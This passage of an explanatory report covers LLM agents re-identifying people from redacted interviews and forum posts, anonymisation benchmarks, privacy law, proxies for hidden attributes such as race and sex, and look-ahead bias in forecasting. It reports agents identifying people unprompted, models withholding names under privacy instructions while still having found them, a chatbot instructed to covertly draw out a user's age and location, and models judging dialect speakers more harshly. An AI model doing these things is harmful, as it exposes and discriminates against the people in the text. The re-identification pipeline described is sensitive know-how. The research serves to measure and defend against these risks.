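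The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* praises Sweeney's work but denies that it is "an indictment of de-identification". Golle's numbers support this view for small tables, where coarser birth dates remove most of the risk. The view is much harder to defend for records like Netflix's. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) wrote in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that making a few attributes coarser doesn't work when the data contain hundreds or thousands of observations of each person.

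### Language models as investigators

Free text resembles the Netflix records, because an outsider may be able to look up any remark in it. The effort required used to protect most texts, since someone had to read the text, notice which details were unusual and search for them. Language models with web search can now do all of this.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents identified more people in the Netflix data than a classical matching method did. When an outsider knew the least about each person, the agents identified 79.2%, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes worked out who someone was during a harmless task, without being asked to identify anyone.

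In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A model with web search linked six of those 24 interviews to specific publications, and the links seemed convincing when Li checked them by hand. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author, so a correct link would identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

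Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists, those who had talked about past research. They judged nine identifications correct and two doubtful. Neither study could check its matches against the true identities. Both studies' fractions also leave out scientists who gave the models less to search for. Of all 125 scientists, Li's six matches make up 5%, and the nine from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues make up 7%.

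Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The users' public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and deleted names, account handles and links from the summary. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%.

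A separate experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a free-roaming agent. It had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, in four stages:

1. Extract. A language model turns each person's scattered posts into a short profile.
2. Search. The system converts each profile to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the accounts with the most similar numbers.
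3. Reason. Language models compare the best candidates and choose one, or none.
4. Calibrate. The system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, the share of people the system correctly matches. At 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method had a recall of 0.1%. The search stage alone reached 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Part of the gain over the Netflix adaptation came from richer input. The older method can't read text, so it received only a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as cities and programming languages.

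People who write more are much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match users' comments in one film forum on Reddit with their comments in others, using only the films they discussed. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are biased. People who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity and probably reveal more than careful users do, even after a model has deleted the obvious identifiers. Recall for ordinary pseudonymous accounts is therefore probably lower than they measured.

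The main tests also guaranteed that everyone had a match to find, which an attacker can't count on. Let π be the share of people who have a match, T the share of those whom the system matches correctly, W the share of those whom it matches wrongly, and F the share of people without a match for whom it gives an answer anyway. Then

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose the system correctly identifies half of the people who have a match, never gives a wrong answer for them, and wrongly names someone for 1% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, every answer is right. If only one person in a hundred does, two thirds of the answers are wrong. An attacker can compensate by raising the confidence required for an answer. In a simulation with Reddit accounts where only one in 10,000 had a match, the system still found about 9% of those matches, and 90% of its answers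 were right.

### What anonymisation tools leave behind

Many organisations run a tool over their text to remove identifying details before they share it or train a model on it. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such tools. It estimates the chance of identifying the right person from the details that remain, rather than counting the identifiers a tool finds, so a tool scores worse for missing a birth date than for missing the person's sex.

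Each test profile contains five attributes of a real, anonymous respondent to a US census survey, such as state, birth date, race and occupation. It also contains one invented direct identifier, such as a name or phone number. GPT-4.1 writes a conversation that conveys this information, for example between a doctor and a patient. After a tool has anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 tries to infer the attributes and the identifier. If it gets the identifier right, the risk is 1. Otherwise, a statistical method uses the census data to estimate the probability that someone in the US population with the correctly inferred attributes is the right person. A probability above one in five counts as re-identification, which corresponds to a group of fewer than five people (k = 5).

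The conversations come in three versions, with the details stated plainly, written in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, or only implied. The table shows the share of people re-identified.

| Tool | Plain | Unusual | Implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
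| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When details appeared in plain form, the tools usually caught the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of other attributes. Tools such as Presidio, a free Microsoft program that looks for names, places and other known types of entity, missed many direct identifiers written in unusual forms. Microsoft's commercial tool Azure did better, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Implied details were harder for the attacker to infer even without the tools, but the average tool hardly reduced the risk they posed.

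The percentages can be used to compare tools, but they don't apply to the average American, because Krčo and colleagues only used profiles whose five attributes were together at least 90% likely to identify the right person.

They also tested adversarial anonymization, the loop in which one model attacks a text and another rewrites it. With plain details, it cut re-identification to 2% when the attacking model had a list of all 15 attribute types in the benchmark. When the list contained only five of them, chosen at random, the figure was 44%, because the loop can only hide the types of detail it has been given to look for.

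### Search, memory and known identities

RAT-Bench calculates whether the remaining details are enough to identify someone. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether an agent finds the right name. They first searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and found 43 people (3.4%) whom a model named consistently across repeated runs. They couldn't check those names, so they made 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model wrote each interview using details from those pages, and reviewers redacted any remaining names and other direct identifiers. People asked to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

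Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular search and reasoning settings. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. The agents had the most trouble finding the right page. The person's name appeared in a configuration's search results for at most 53.3% of the interviews, but when it did appear, the agents identified the person correctly 91% of the time.

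Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15–28% of the people without any search. They could only have used knowledge stored in their weights, so blocking web access would not have protected the people they identified.

Even with search, the models sometimes only looked up a name they had already guessed. Kimi K3 searched for the right name before the name appeared in any result about as often as it found the name in the results. When Wen and Li reran these cases without search, it got 81% right where it had guessed first and 25% right where it had found the name in the results.

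These people had chosen to be public, so the rates would be lower for most of the population. The models may also have trained on the original Reddit posts, which Wen and Li could block from the search results but not from the models' memory. The rates also varied by occupation. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors, whose work is well indexed online, but only 6% of actors.

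### False details and instructions not to tell

Wen and Li tried several defences on a sample of 143 interviews. For each interview, at least one of 12 configurations had already identified the person in it.

| Defence | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Entity masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redacting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
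| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After entity masking, at least one of the 12 configurations still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. An attacker using only one configuration would do worse. But agents' answers vary from run to run, so a second attempt might have missed a few people even without masking. Masking did little because most of the clues came from ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a period of years.

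Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, and no configuration identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models treated a false detail as a transcription error because it contradicted the rest of the text, and kept the right candidate. False details also make the text less useful for research and could lead an agent to name a stranger. In the main experiment, when an agent had the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, 82% of the answers named a specific wrong person.

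Instructing the models not to identify anyone lowered accuracy the most, but it mainly changed what the models wrote in their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview identified nobody correctly under the instruction, although the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Across all configurations, a search had already found the right name in 37% of the cases where the answer withheld one. More than half of the answers without a name still described the person in detail, and one gave the person's research field, two named institutions and an unusual job title. Some models mostly didn't follow the instruction, and an attacker who runs an open model can leave it out.

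Deletion works much better when it targets the details that identify the particular person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a system on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews in which an agent had found the interviewee or a small group that included them. The system first uses a model with web search to find which details could identify the speaker, then rewrites only the passages that reveal them. Three attacking models identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people after entity masking, 10 to 12 after adversarial anonymization with a fixed list of eight attributes, and 0 to 7 after the new method. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information that the benchmark counted as useful for research.

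Some kinds of text also seem safer than interviews. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Swiss court rulings which found that language models posed little risk to people in well-anonymised cases, though the researchers warned that this could change.

### When the law counts data as anonymous

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital may treat records as de-identified once it has deleted 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could still identify a patient. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying patients is very small. The 18 kinds include names, phone numbers, every part of a date except the year, and most places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can usually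 stay. As Golle notes, Sweeney's findings influenced these rules, which would have prevented the match with the Cambridge voter list.

The list works much less well for free text. Its last item covers any other unique characteristic, which could include a description of a patient's research project. But a tool that searches for names, dates and numbers won't flag that description, so a person has to recognize that it is unique.

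The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by any means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Replacing the names isn't enough, because the law still protects data that someone could link back to a person with additional information. An attempt like Li's costs 50 cents and takes four minutes, so it is hard to dismiss as too expensive to be likely. Its success depends on the person, and for most of the 1,250 interviews no model found a stable match.

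The United Kingdom's data protection regulator uses a motivated intruder test, which assesses whether a reasonably competent person without specialist skills or prior knowledge could identify someone using public sources such as the internet. Krčo and colleagues report that the regulator's recent guidance specifically requires data holders to consider language models. An agent with web search gives an intruder some of the skills that the test used to exclude. For health data, the UK standard also accepts k-anonymity with k = 5, but this is difficult to apply to an interview because it has no fixed columns.

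Whether someone counts as identifiable under the GDPR and UK tests can change as technology improves. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, used search to identify 42% of the people in Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

Narayanan and Shmatikov argued in 2019 that data holders should have to show that nobody can link their data to people, rather than critics having to show that someone can. For a table with a few columns, a holder can come close by counting how many people share each combination of values. For free text, the best available evidence is a failed attempt to identify people, which only covers the models and web pages that existed at the time.

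## Inferring a hidden attribute from proxies

An organisation that can't identify someone may still be able to infer their sex, race or age. Banks, hospitals and employers often delete these attributes from their data so that decisions won't depend on them. But deletion doesn't remove the information if the data still contain proxies, which are features that are statistically related to the deleted attribute and can be used in its place.

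The Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test prediction methods, has one column for sex and another for relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". If someone deletes the sex column, the relationship column still shows the sex of everyone listed as a husband or a wife.

Other attributes can be inferred only from several features combined. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even if no single page does. Researchers call this a redundant encoding of the attribute. To measure its strength, Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the deleted attribute from all the remaining features. They score the classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, which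 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

If the encoding is perfect, deleting the attribute makes no difference to which decisions are possible. Suppose the remaining features X determine the attribute A exactly, so that A = g(X) for some function g. Then any rule f(X, A) that uses the attribute has a twin that doesn't:

h(X) = f(X, g(X)).

The rule h never receives A but makes the same decision as f about every person. For example, a lender that required a higher income from married women than from married men could get the same results by requiring a higher income from wives than from husbands. If A can be guessed correctly from X for only 95% of people, h still agrees with f for at least 95% of them.

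### How weak proxies add up

Suppose two groups are the same size and a weak proxy matches a person's group 70% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Suppose also that an observer has three such proxies and that they are independent given the group, meaning that within a group, a match on one doesn't make a match on another more likely. If the observer picks the group most of them indicate, they are right when all three proxies match (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. With nine proxies the figure is 90%, and with fifteen it is 95%.

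The observer's confidence varies widely from person to person around the average. Each proxy multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favor of the group it points to. For 37% of people, all three proxies point to the same group, and the observer can be 93% sure. For everyone else, two opposing proxies cancel out, and the remaining one leaves the observer 70% sure.

Real proxies usually carry some of the same information. A person's postcode and school, for instance, both reflect where they live. Small groups are also harder to detect. If a group makes up 3% of the population, one proxy pointing to it raises the probability that a person belongs to it to only 6.7%. So fifteen weakly related columns in a bank's data will often leave that probability well below 95%.

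Free text can contain many more clues than a table. Staab and colleagues, whose Reddit study supplied the hook turn example, tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal attributes from people's posts. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, place of birth 93%, age 78% and income 63%. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 51% right overall in its smallest version and 66% in its largest.

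These percentages cover only the attributes that Staab and colleagues' human labellers had inferred with reasonable certainty, about two of the eight per profile, so they don't mean that GPT-4 could tell the income of 63% of Reddit users. GPT-4 therefore came close to matching a careful human reader, but at about a hundredth of the cost and in far less time. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) later used a group of GPT-4 agents that could infer any kind of attribute, and got an average of 86 per Reddit user, although some were wrong.

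A chatbot can also draw out proxies that a user wouldn't otherwise provide. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One played a friendly conversation partner with a hidden instruction to find out the user's location, age and sex, and the other played a user told not to reveal them. The first copy still guessed 59% of the attributes correctly.

### The argument for leaving the attribute out

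Many organisations rely on "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fair under this standard if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes such as race or sex. Some rules push organisations towards this standard. According to the paper, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

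The argument behind the standard has three steps:

1. The attribute is not an input to the model.
2. So the model cannot use the attribute.
3. So the model's decisions do not depend on the attribute.

The claim about inputs is easy to check in a table but harder to check in a biography or an X-ray, because these have no column for sex or race and someone has to decide which words or pixels to delete.

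A model can't read a deleted column, but it can still use the attribute that the column recorded. With the rule about husbands and wives, for example, it can use sex without a sex column.

The conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that changing only the deleted entry would not change any decision. That is true, but it is also true of a lender that deletes the column for sex and then rejects every applicant listed as a wife. The conclusion could also mean that men and women get similar decisions overall, which doesn't follow from the premises. Even a model that infers nothing about sex can approve fewer women if it relies on income and the women in its data earn less.

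*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) explains that US anti-discrimination law treats these problems separately. Disparate treatment generally means basing decisions on a protected attribute or a proxy for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking process has worse results for one group. Deleting a column does not prove that a lender has avoided proxies or that its results are equal across groups.

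### Biographies without names or pronouns

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested how much information about gender remains in text after the obvious words are deleted. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained programs to predict each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence. In one version of the data, they deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr".

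They then trained other programs to predict gender from the edited text. The data for this test contained equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so knowing the occupation did not help predict gender. The programs were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, so the whole edited biography was about as informative as the single weak proxy in the example above.

The words that one program relied on most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Someone could have deleted these too, so part of the failure was incomplete deletion. But many words in the vocabulary were correlated with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all of them wouldn't be feasible.

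With the gendered words left in, the simplest program for predicting occupation recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so an employer using it to find candidates would have made the imbalance worse. Deleting the words reduced such gaps across occupations and left overall accuracy about the same. Large gaps remained in some occupations, though, and the programs still tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation.

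Unexpectedly, a neural network trained on biographies with words including "she" deleted gave more attention to "she" in unedited biographies than a network that had trained with the word. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the network's word vectors, which came from a much larger collection of web text and already related "she" to other words.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that were written by language models, then anonymised and converted to gender-neutral wording. Gender was still strongly recoverable for every model family, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. In the résumés by Qwen, a family of Chinese models, the words that indicated gender included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). Since models wrote the résumés, these results show how models describe men and women, and real applicants may describe themselves differently.

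### Race in X-rays

People can read the proxies in a biography, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a case where nobody could identify the proxy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, they trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On three large sets of chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. They did nearly as well on X-rays from hospitals that had contributed no training data.

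Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, hardly lowered the networks' scores. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

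Adding noise did reduce the AUC, to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. But a hospital can't blur its X-rays this much and still use them for diagnosis. The information about race seems to be spread throughout the image, so deleting any one part wouldn't remove it. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making such models "colorblind" by deleting features could be impossible.

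The study shows that a network can learn to recognise race when trained to, but not that a network trained to detect disease bases its diagnoses on race. To investigate this, Gichoya and colleagues trained a probe to read race from a disease detector's internal states. The probe succeeded, and they concluded that the detector was at risk of relying on race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this test can't show whether a disease detector uses information about race. For example, symbols scattered over a map might be blue in the north-east half and orange in the south-west half. The symbols in the north-west half are crosses, and those in the south-east half are circles. A network needs both map coordinates to classify the symbols by colour. Someone can then work out the shape from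 the same coordinates, even though shape doesn't help predict colour. Similarly, a disease detector could contain information about race without using it.

Unequal error rates don't prove that a model uses a hidden attribute, either. Glocker and colleagues set their detectors to wrongly clear 20% of patients who had a recorded finding. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in one dataset and 25% in another. When they resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equally large and similar in age and rates of disease, these figures fell to 20% and 21%, so much of the gap came from differences between the groups in the test data. For fluid around the lungs, however, a gap remained after resampling.

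### Models that act on proxies

The clearest evidence that models act on a proxy comes from research on dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English, without mentioning race. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so that one might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". Others were unrelated and could also differ in topic. The paired and unrelated tweets gave similar results overall.

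The researchers asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to make decisions about the people who wrote the tweets. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of the standard dialect. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8%.

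No real court would decide a case this way, and these models are several generations old. But because the tweets were paired, the results are hard to explain by anything other than the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't account for the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the models first inferred the speakers' race or associated the dialect directly with crime and low-status work, though the outcome for the speaker is the same either way.

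Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on their responses to the dialect. A model's explicit statements about race are therefore a poor test of whether a proxy affects its decisions.

Recent studies of résumés have reached different conclusions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. When evaluating the résumés, the models favoured those with markers of Chinese and white men.

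An employer could respond by deleting the languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. Every version listed English as the only language, and the versions of each résumé differed only in a final section about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models had to choose among five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) or answer that they couldn't tell. The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

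When the same models scored candidates for the job, any common effect of having a minority rather than an Anglo background was less than 0.13 points out of 100. This suggests that the models could infer ethnicity without acting on it. But all the candidates met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted everyone, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on borderline applicants.

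Chen and Xiao also found that the design of such tests can make models appear biased. When models had to choose between two résumés, they mostly picked whichever came first, and in one comparison they appeared to select one group only 39% as often as Anglo candidates. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time. This doesn't refute the findings of Tan and colleagues, who used different résumés and groups, but it is a reason to check a study's question format before treating a difference as discrimination.

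A model trained for accuracy is more likely to use a proxy when the attribute helps predict the recorded outcome. If managers used to reject qualified women, a model trained on their decisions can predict those decisions better by inferring who is a woman. Ceccon and colleagues simulated this by switching favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for disadvantaged groups in the training data, while keeping the test data correct. They found that biased records combined with proxies could lead to much more discrimination than having few members of a group in the training data.

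### What unawareness does achieve

Defenders of unawareness still have a good case for deleting the attribute, because deletion prevents a program from using it explicitly. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words in unedited biographies, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the program. A program that never receives those words can't change its answer because of them.

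The rule is also easy to audit, because an inspector can read the list of inputs without knowing any applicant's race or sex. Comparing outcomes between groups requires that information, which the lender may not be allowed to collect and applicants may not want to give. Lenders often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which makes the comparison less reliable. But a lender that collects no such data will find it harder to notice when a proxy is causing harm.

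Some proxies are also directly relevant to the prediction. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but they also help predict whether someone will repay a loan. A long credit history suggests that a person is older and also contains more evidence of how they handle debt. Deleting every feature that correlates with a protected attribute would leave a lender with very little information. Sharma cites a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with a group. A credit score wouldn't count under this definition. But the definition is hard to apply to a feature that predicts repayment partly because of its association with a group and partly independently of it.

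### Measuring a proxy and adjusting it

Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, argues that when lenders decide which features to keep, the usual measures of association can miss serious proxies because those measures are averages. Suppose 1% of applicants have an unusual value in some column, and nearly all of them belong to one group. The lender can learn little from it about the other 99%, so the column's average association with the group is low, but a model can still single out the people with that value.

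Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing part of each feature. It divides the feature's values into regions, finds the share of group members in each region, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T. The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on a chosen strength of evidence, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B is the factor by which the region multiplies the odds of group membership. With B = 19, a group that makes up half the population has a threshold of 95%, while a group that makes up 3% has a threshold of 37%. If the lender used 95% for both, it would flag a proxy for the smaller group only if the proxy multiplied the odds by about 614.

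In a simulation, only 1% of people had a certain value of a feature. The share of group members among those people rose to 92%, but the mutual information between the feature and the group was just 0.014. On the Adult data, the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for men and "Wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged three countries of birth, China, India and Vietnam, as proxies for the category "Asian-Pacific Islander", although being born in the United States had higher mutual information with that category than being born in any of the three.

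Lenders typically delete a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which also discards whatever else it could predict. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead, using a second model to correct each person's value based on their other features, so that no range of adjusted values strongly predicts group membership. In California census data, a low level of education was a proxy for the category "some other race". Deleting education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. With one type of adjuster, the adjusted feature preserved 51% to 89% of the AUC lost by deletion, at the settings that reduced the proxy most.

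The adjustment works on only one feature at a time and doesn't remove any information from the input as a whole. The final model receives the adjusted feature along with the features used to compute the correction. A flexible enough model could therefore compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Whether a model does this depends on its training, but passing the test doesn't rule it out.

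### Inference and leak

When GPT-4 infers that a Reddit user lives in Melbourne, it applies a general pattern that it learned mostly from other people's writing. Some would say that such an inference isn't a leak. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gives the example of a man whose insurer knows he smokes and raises his premium after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his records, so Dwork doesn't count this as a leak of his information. Differential privacy protects him only against harm that depends on his taking part in the study.

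Dwork's reasoning applies to the data from which a model or study learned the pattern. Even if OpenAI deleted all of the Reddit user's posts from GPT-4's training data, the model would still contain information about hook turns. If this counted as a leak of the user's data, almost any medical discovery would count as a breach of privacy. Staab and colleagues similarly distinguish memorisation, which can only expose what was in the training data, from inference, which can affect anyone whose text a model processes.

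This reasoning doesn't apply to data about the person in the model's input. In Dwork's example, the insurer already knows that the man smokes. Suppose instead that it deletes his answer about smoking from his application, but the application still shows that he buys nicotine patches. If 15% of applicants smoke, but 80% of those who buy patches do, the insurer can still use the purchase to raise its estimate of the chance that he smokes from 15% to 80%. Deleting the man's records from the medical study wouldn't change this estimate, but deleting the purchase from his application would bring it back to 15%.

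It also fails when a supposed pattern comes from very few people. If a study includes only one smoker from a small village, its findings about smokers in that village simply describe that person's medical record. Leaving the person out would change the findings, so this is a leak by Dwork's standard as well.

Whether the input leaked an applicant's sex matters little for discrimination. If a model infers from an applicant's hobbies that she is a woman and marks her down, she could lose the job because of a pattern in other people's data. A man with the same hobbies could also lose the job if the model wrongly infers that he is a woman.

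## Withholding facts from forecasting models and agents

Banks and employers try to hide facts about the people their models assess, while some users of language models want to withhold facts about the world or about the model's own situation. A researcher who tests a model's forecasts on past events has to hide how those events turned out. A developer may want a model to learn biology without learning how to make a weapon. An evaluator who wants to see how a model normally behaves won't tell it that the task is a test. Even if these users delete every statement of the fact, the model may still remember it or work it out.

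### Forecasting the past

The quickest way to test a forecasting method is backtesting, which means running it on past events and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Backtesting has a flaw when the forecaster is a language model, because the training data may cover those events. For example, a model trained on data up to 2024 has been trained on accounts of 2020. If it uses them to forecast 2020, the test suffers from look-ahead bias, meaning that the forecast relies on information nobody had at the time.

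*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives an example from 28 July 2020, when a headline reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model rated this as good news for the share price with complete confidence, and the shares rose 318% the next day. The model would have given the same answer whether it inferred that the loan would help Kodak or recalled the widely reported surge.

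Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define the bias by comparing the real model with a hypothetical one trained the same way, but only on text from before the forecast date. A task is safe to backtest if both models would give the same answer. Copying a company's name out of an article is usually safe, but judging the article's tone often isn't. The hypothetical model might rate a 2007 article about housing as optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 crash rates it as negative. The article contains nothing from the future. The hindsight is in the model's background knowledge (K in the notation of the first section), so choosing the context C carefully won't keep it out.

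Telling the model to forget doesn't work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010's end and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its training cutoff in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were only a handful of those. Even a drop in accuracy under the instruction would have proved little, since a model that has memorized an outcome can still imitate a less accurate forecaster.

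### Hiding the company

If a researcher can't remove what a model has learned about a company's later performance, they can try to hide which company the news is about. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" and prompted GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to classify each headline as good or bad for the share price. They were concerned about two kinds of error. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model might answer "bad" because its training data included the poor earnings that followed, which is look-ahead bias, or "good" because it associates Google with doing well, which they call the distraction effect.

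A headline about Blahblahblah's new iPhone still identifies Apple, so they also replaced up to 20 products and services per company. Some clues remained. One headline became "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah", and many people who play video games know that Halo belongs to Microsoft. In another, they replaced the name of the chipmaker AMD but left Xilinx, which AMD was about to merge with.

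Glasserman and Lin then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. In the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data, trading on the masked headlines earned higher returns than trading on the originals. Remembering outcomes would have favoured the originals, so Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias increased them. The effect was strongest for large companies. After the training cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall. The comparison measures the effect of including a company's name, but it can't detect memories of companies that the model recognised without their names.

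Engelberg and colleagues (2025) went further with a method they call entity neutering. One model masks and paraphrases the text until another model can no longer name the company, a process similar to adversarial anonymization. In a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles, several models identified the company no more often than chance, and the rewriting usually preserved the articles' tone.

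Longer texts are harder to neuter. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied the method to an earnings call in which managers of the furniture company Ethan Allen discussed results with investors. The masked text had no company names, numbers, places or dates, yet GPT-4o correctly named the company, the quarter and the year. The remaining language, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe as generic, still mentions design centers, a retail division and a change in the tax laws. Together, these details considerably narrow the possible companies and dates. GPT-4o also recognised every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

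A model's forecast may still reflect hindsight even if the model fails to name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that industry patterns or general economic conditions could also trigger recall of memorized information. For instance, if managers describe a credit crunch and falling house prices, a model may recall how 2008 ended without identifying the speakers.

### Picking the company out of a line-up

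In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (November 2026), Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues measured how well masking hides the identities of large US companies from current models. They tested decision models, which return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. They replaced the names of companies and people, share tickers and dates, and removed every mention of a price move. They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share, because these are often the news itself.

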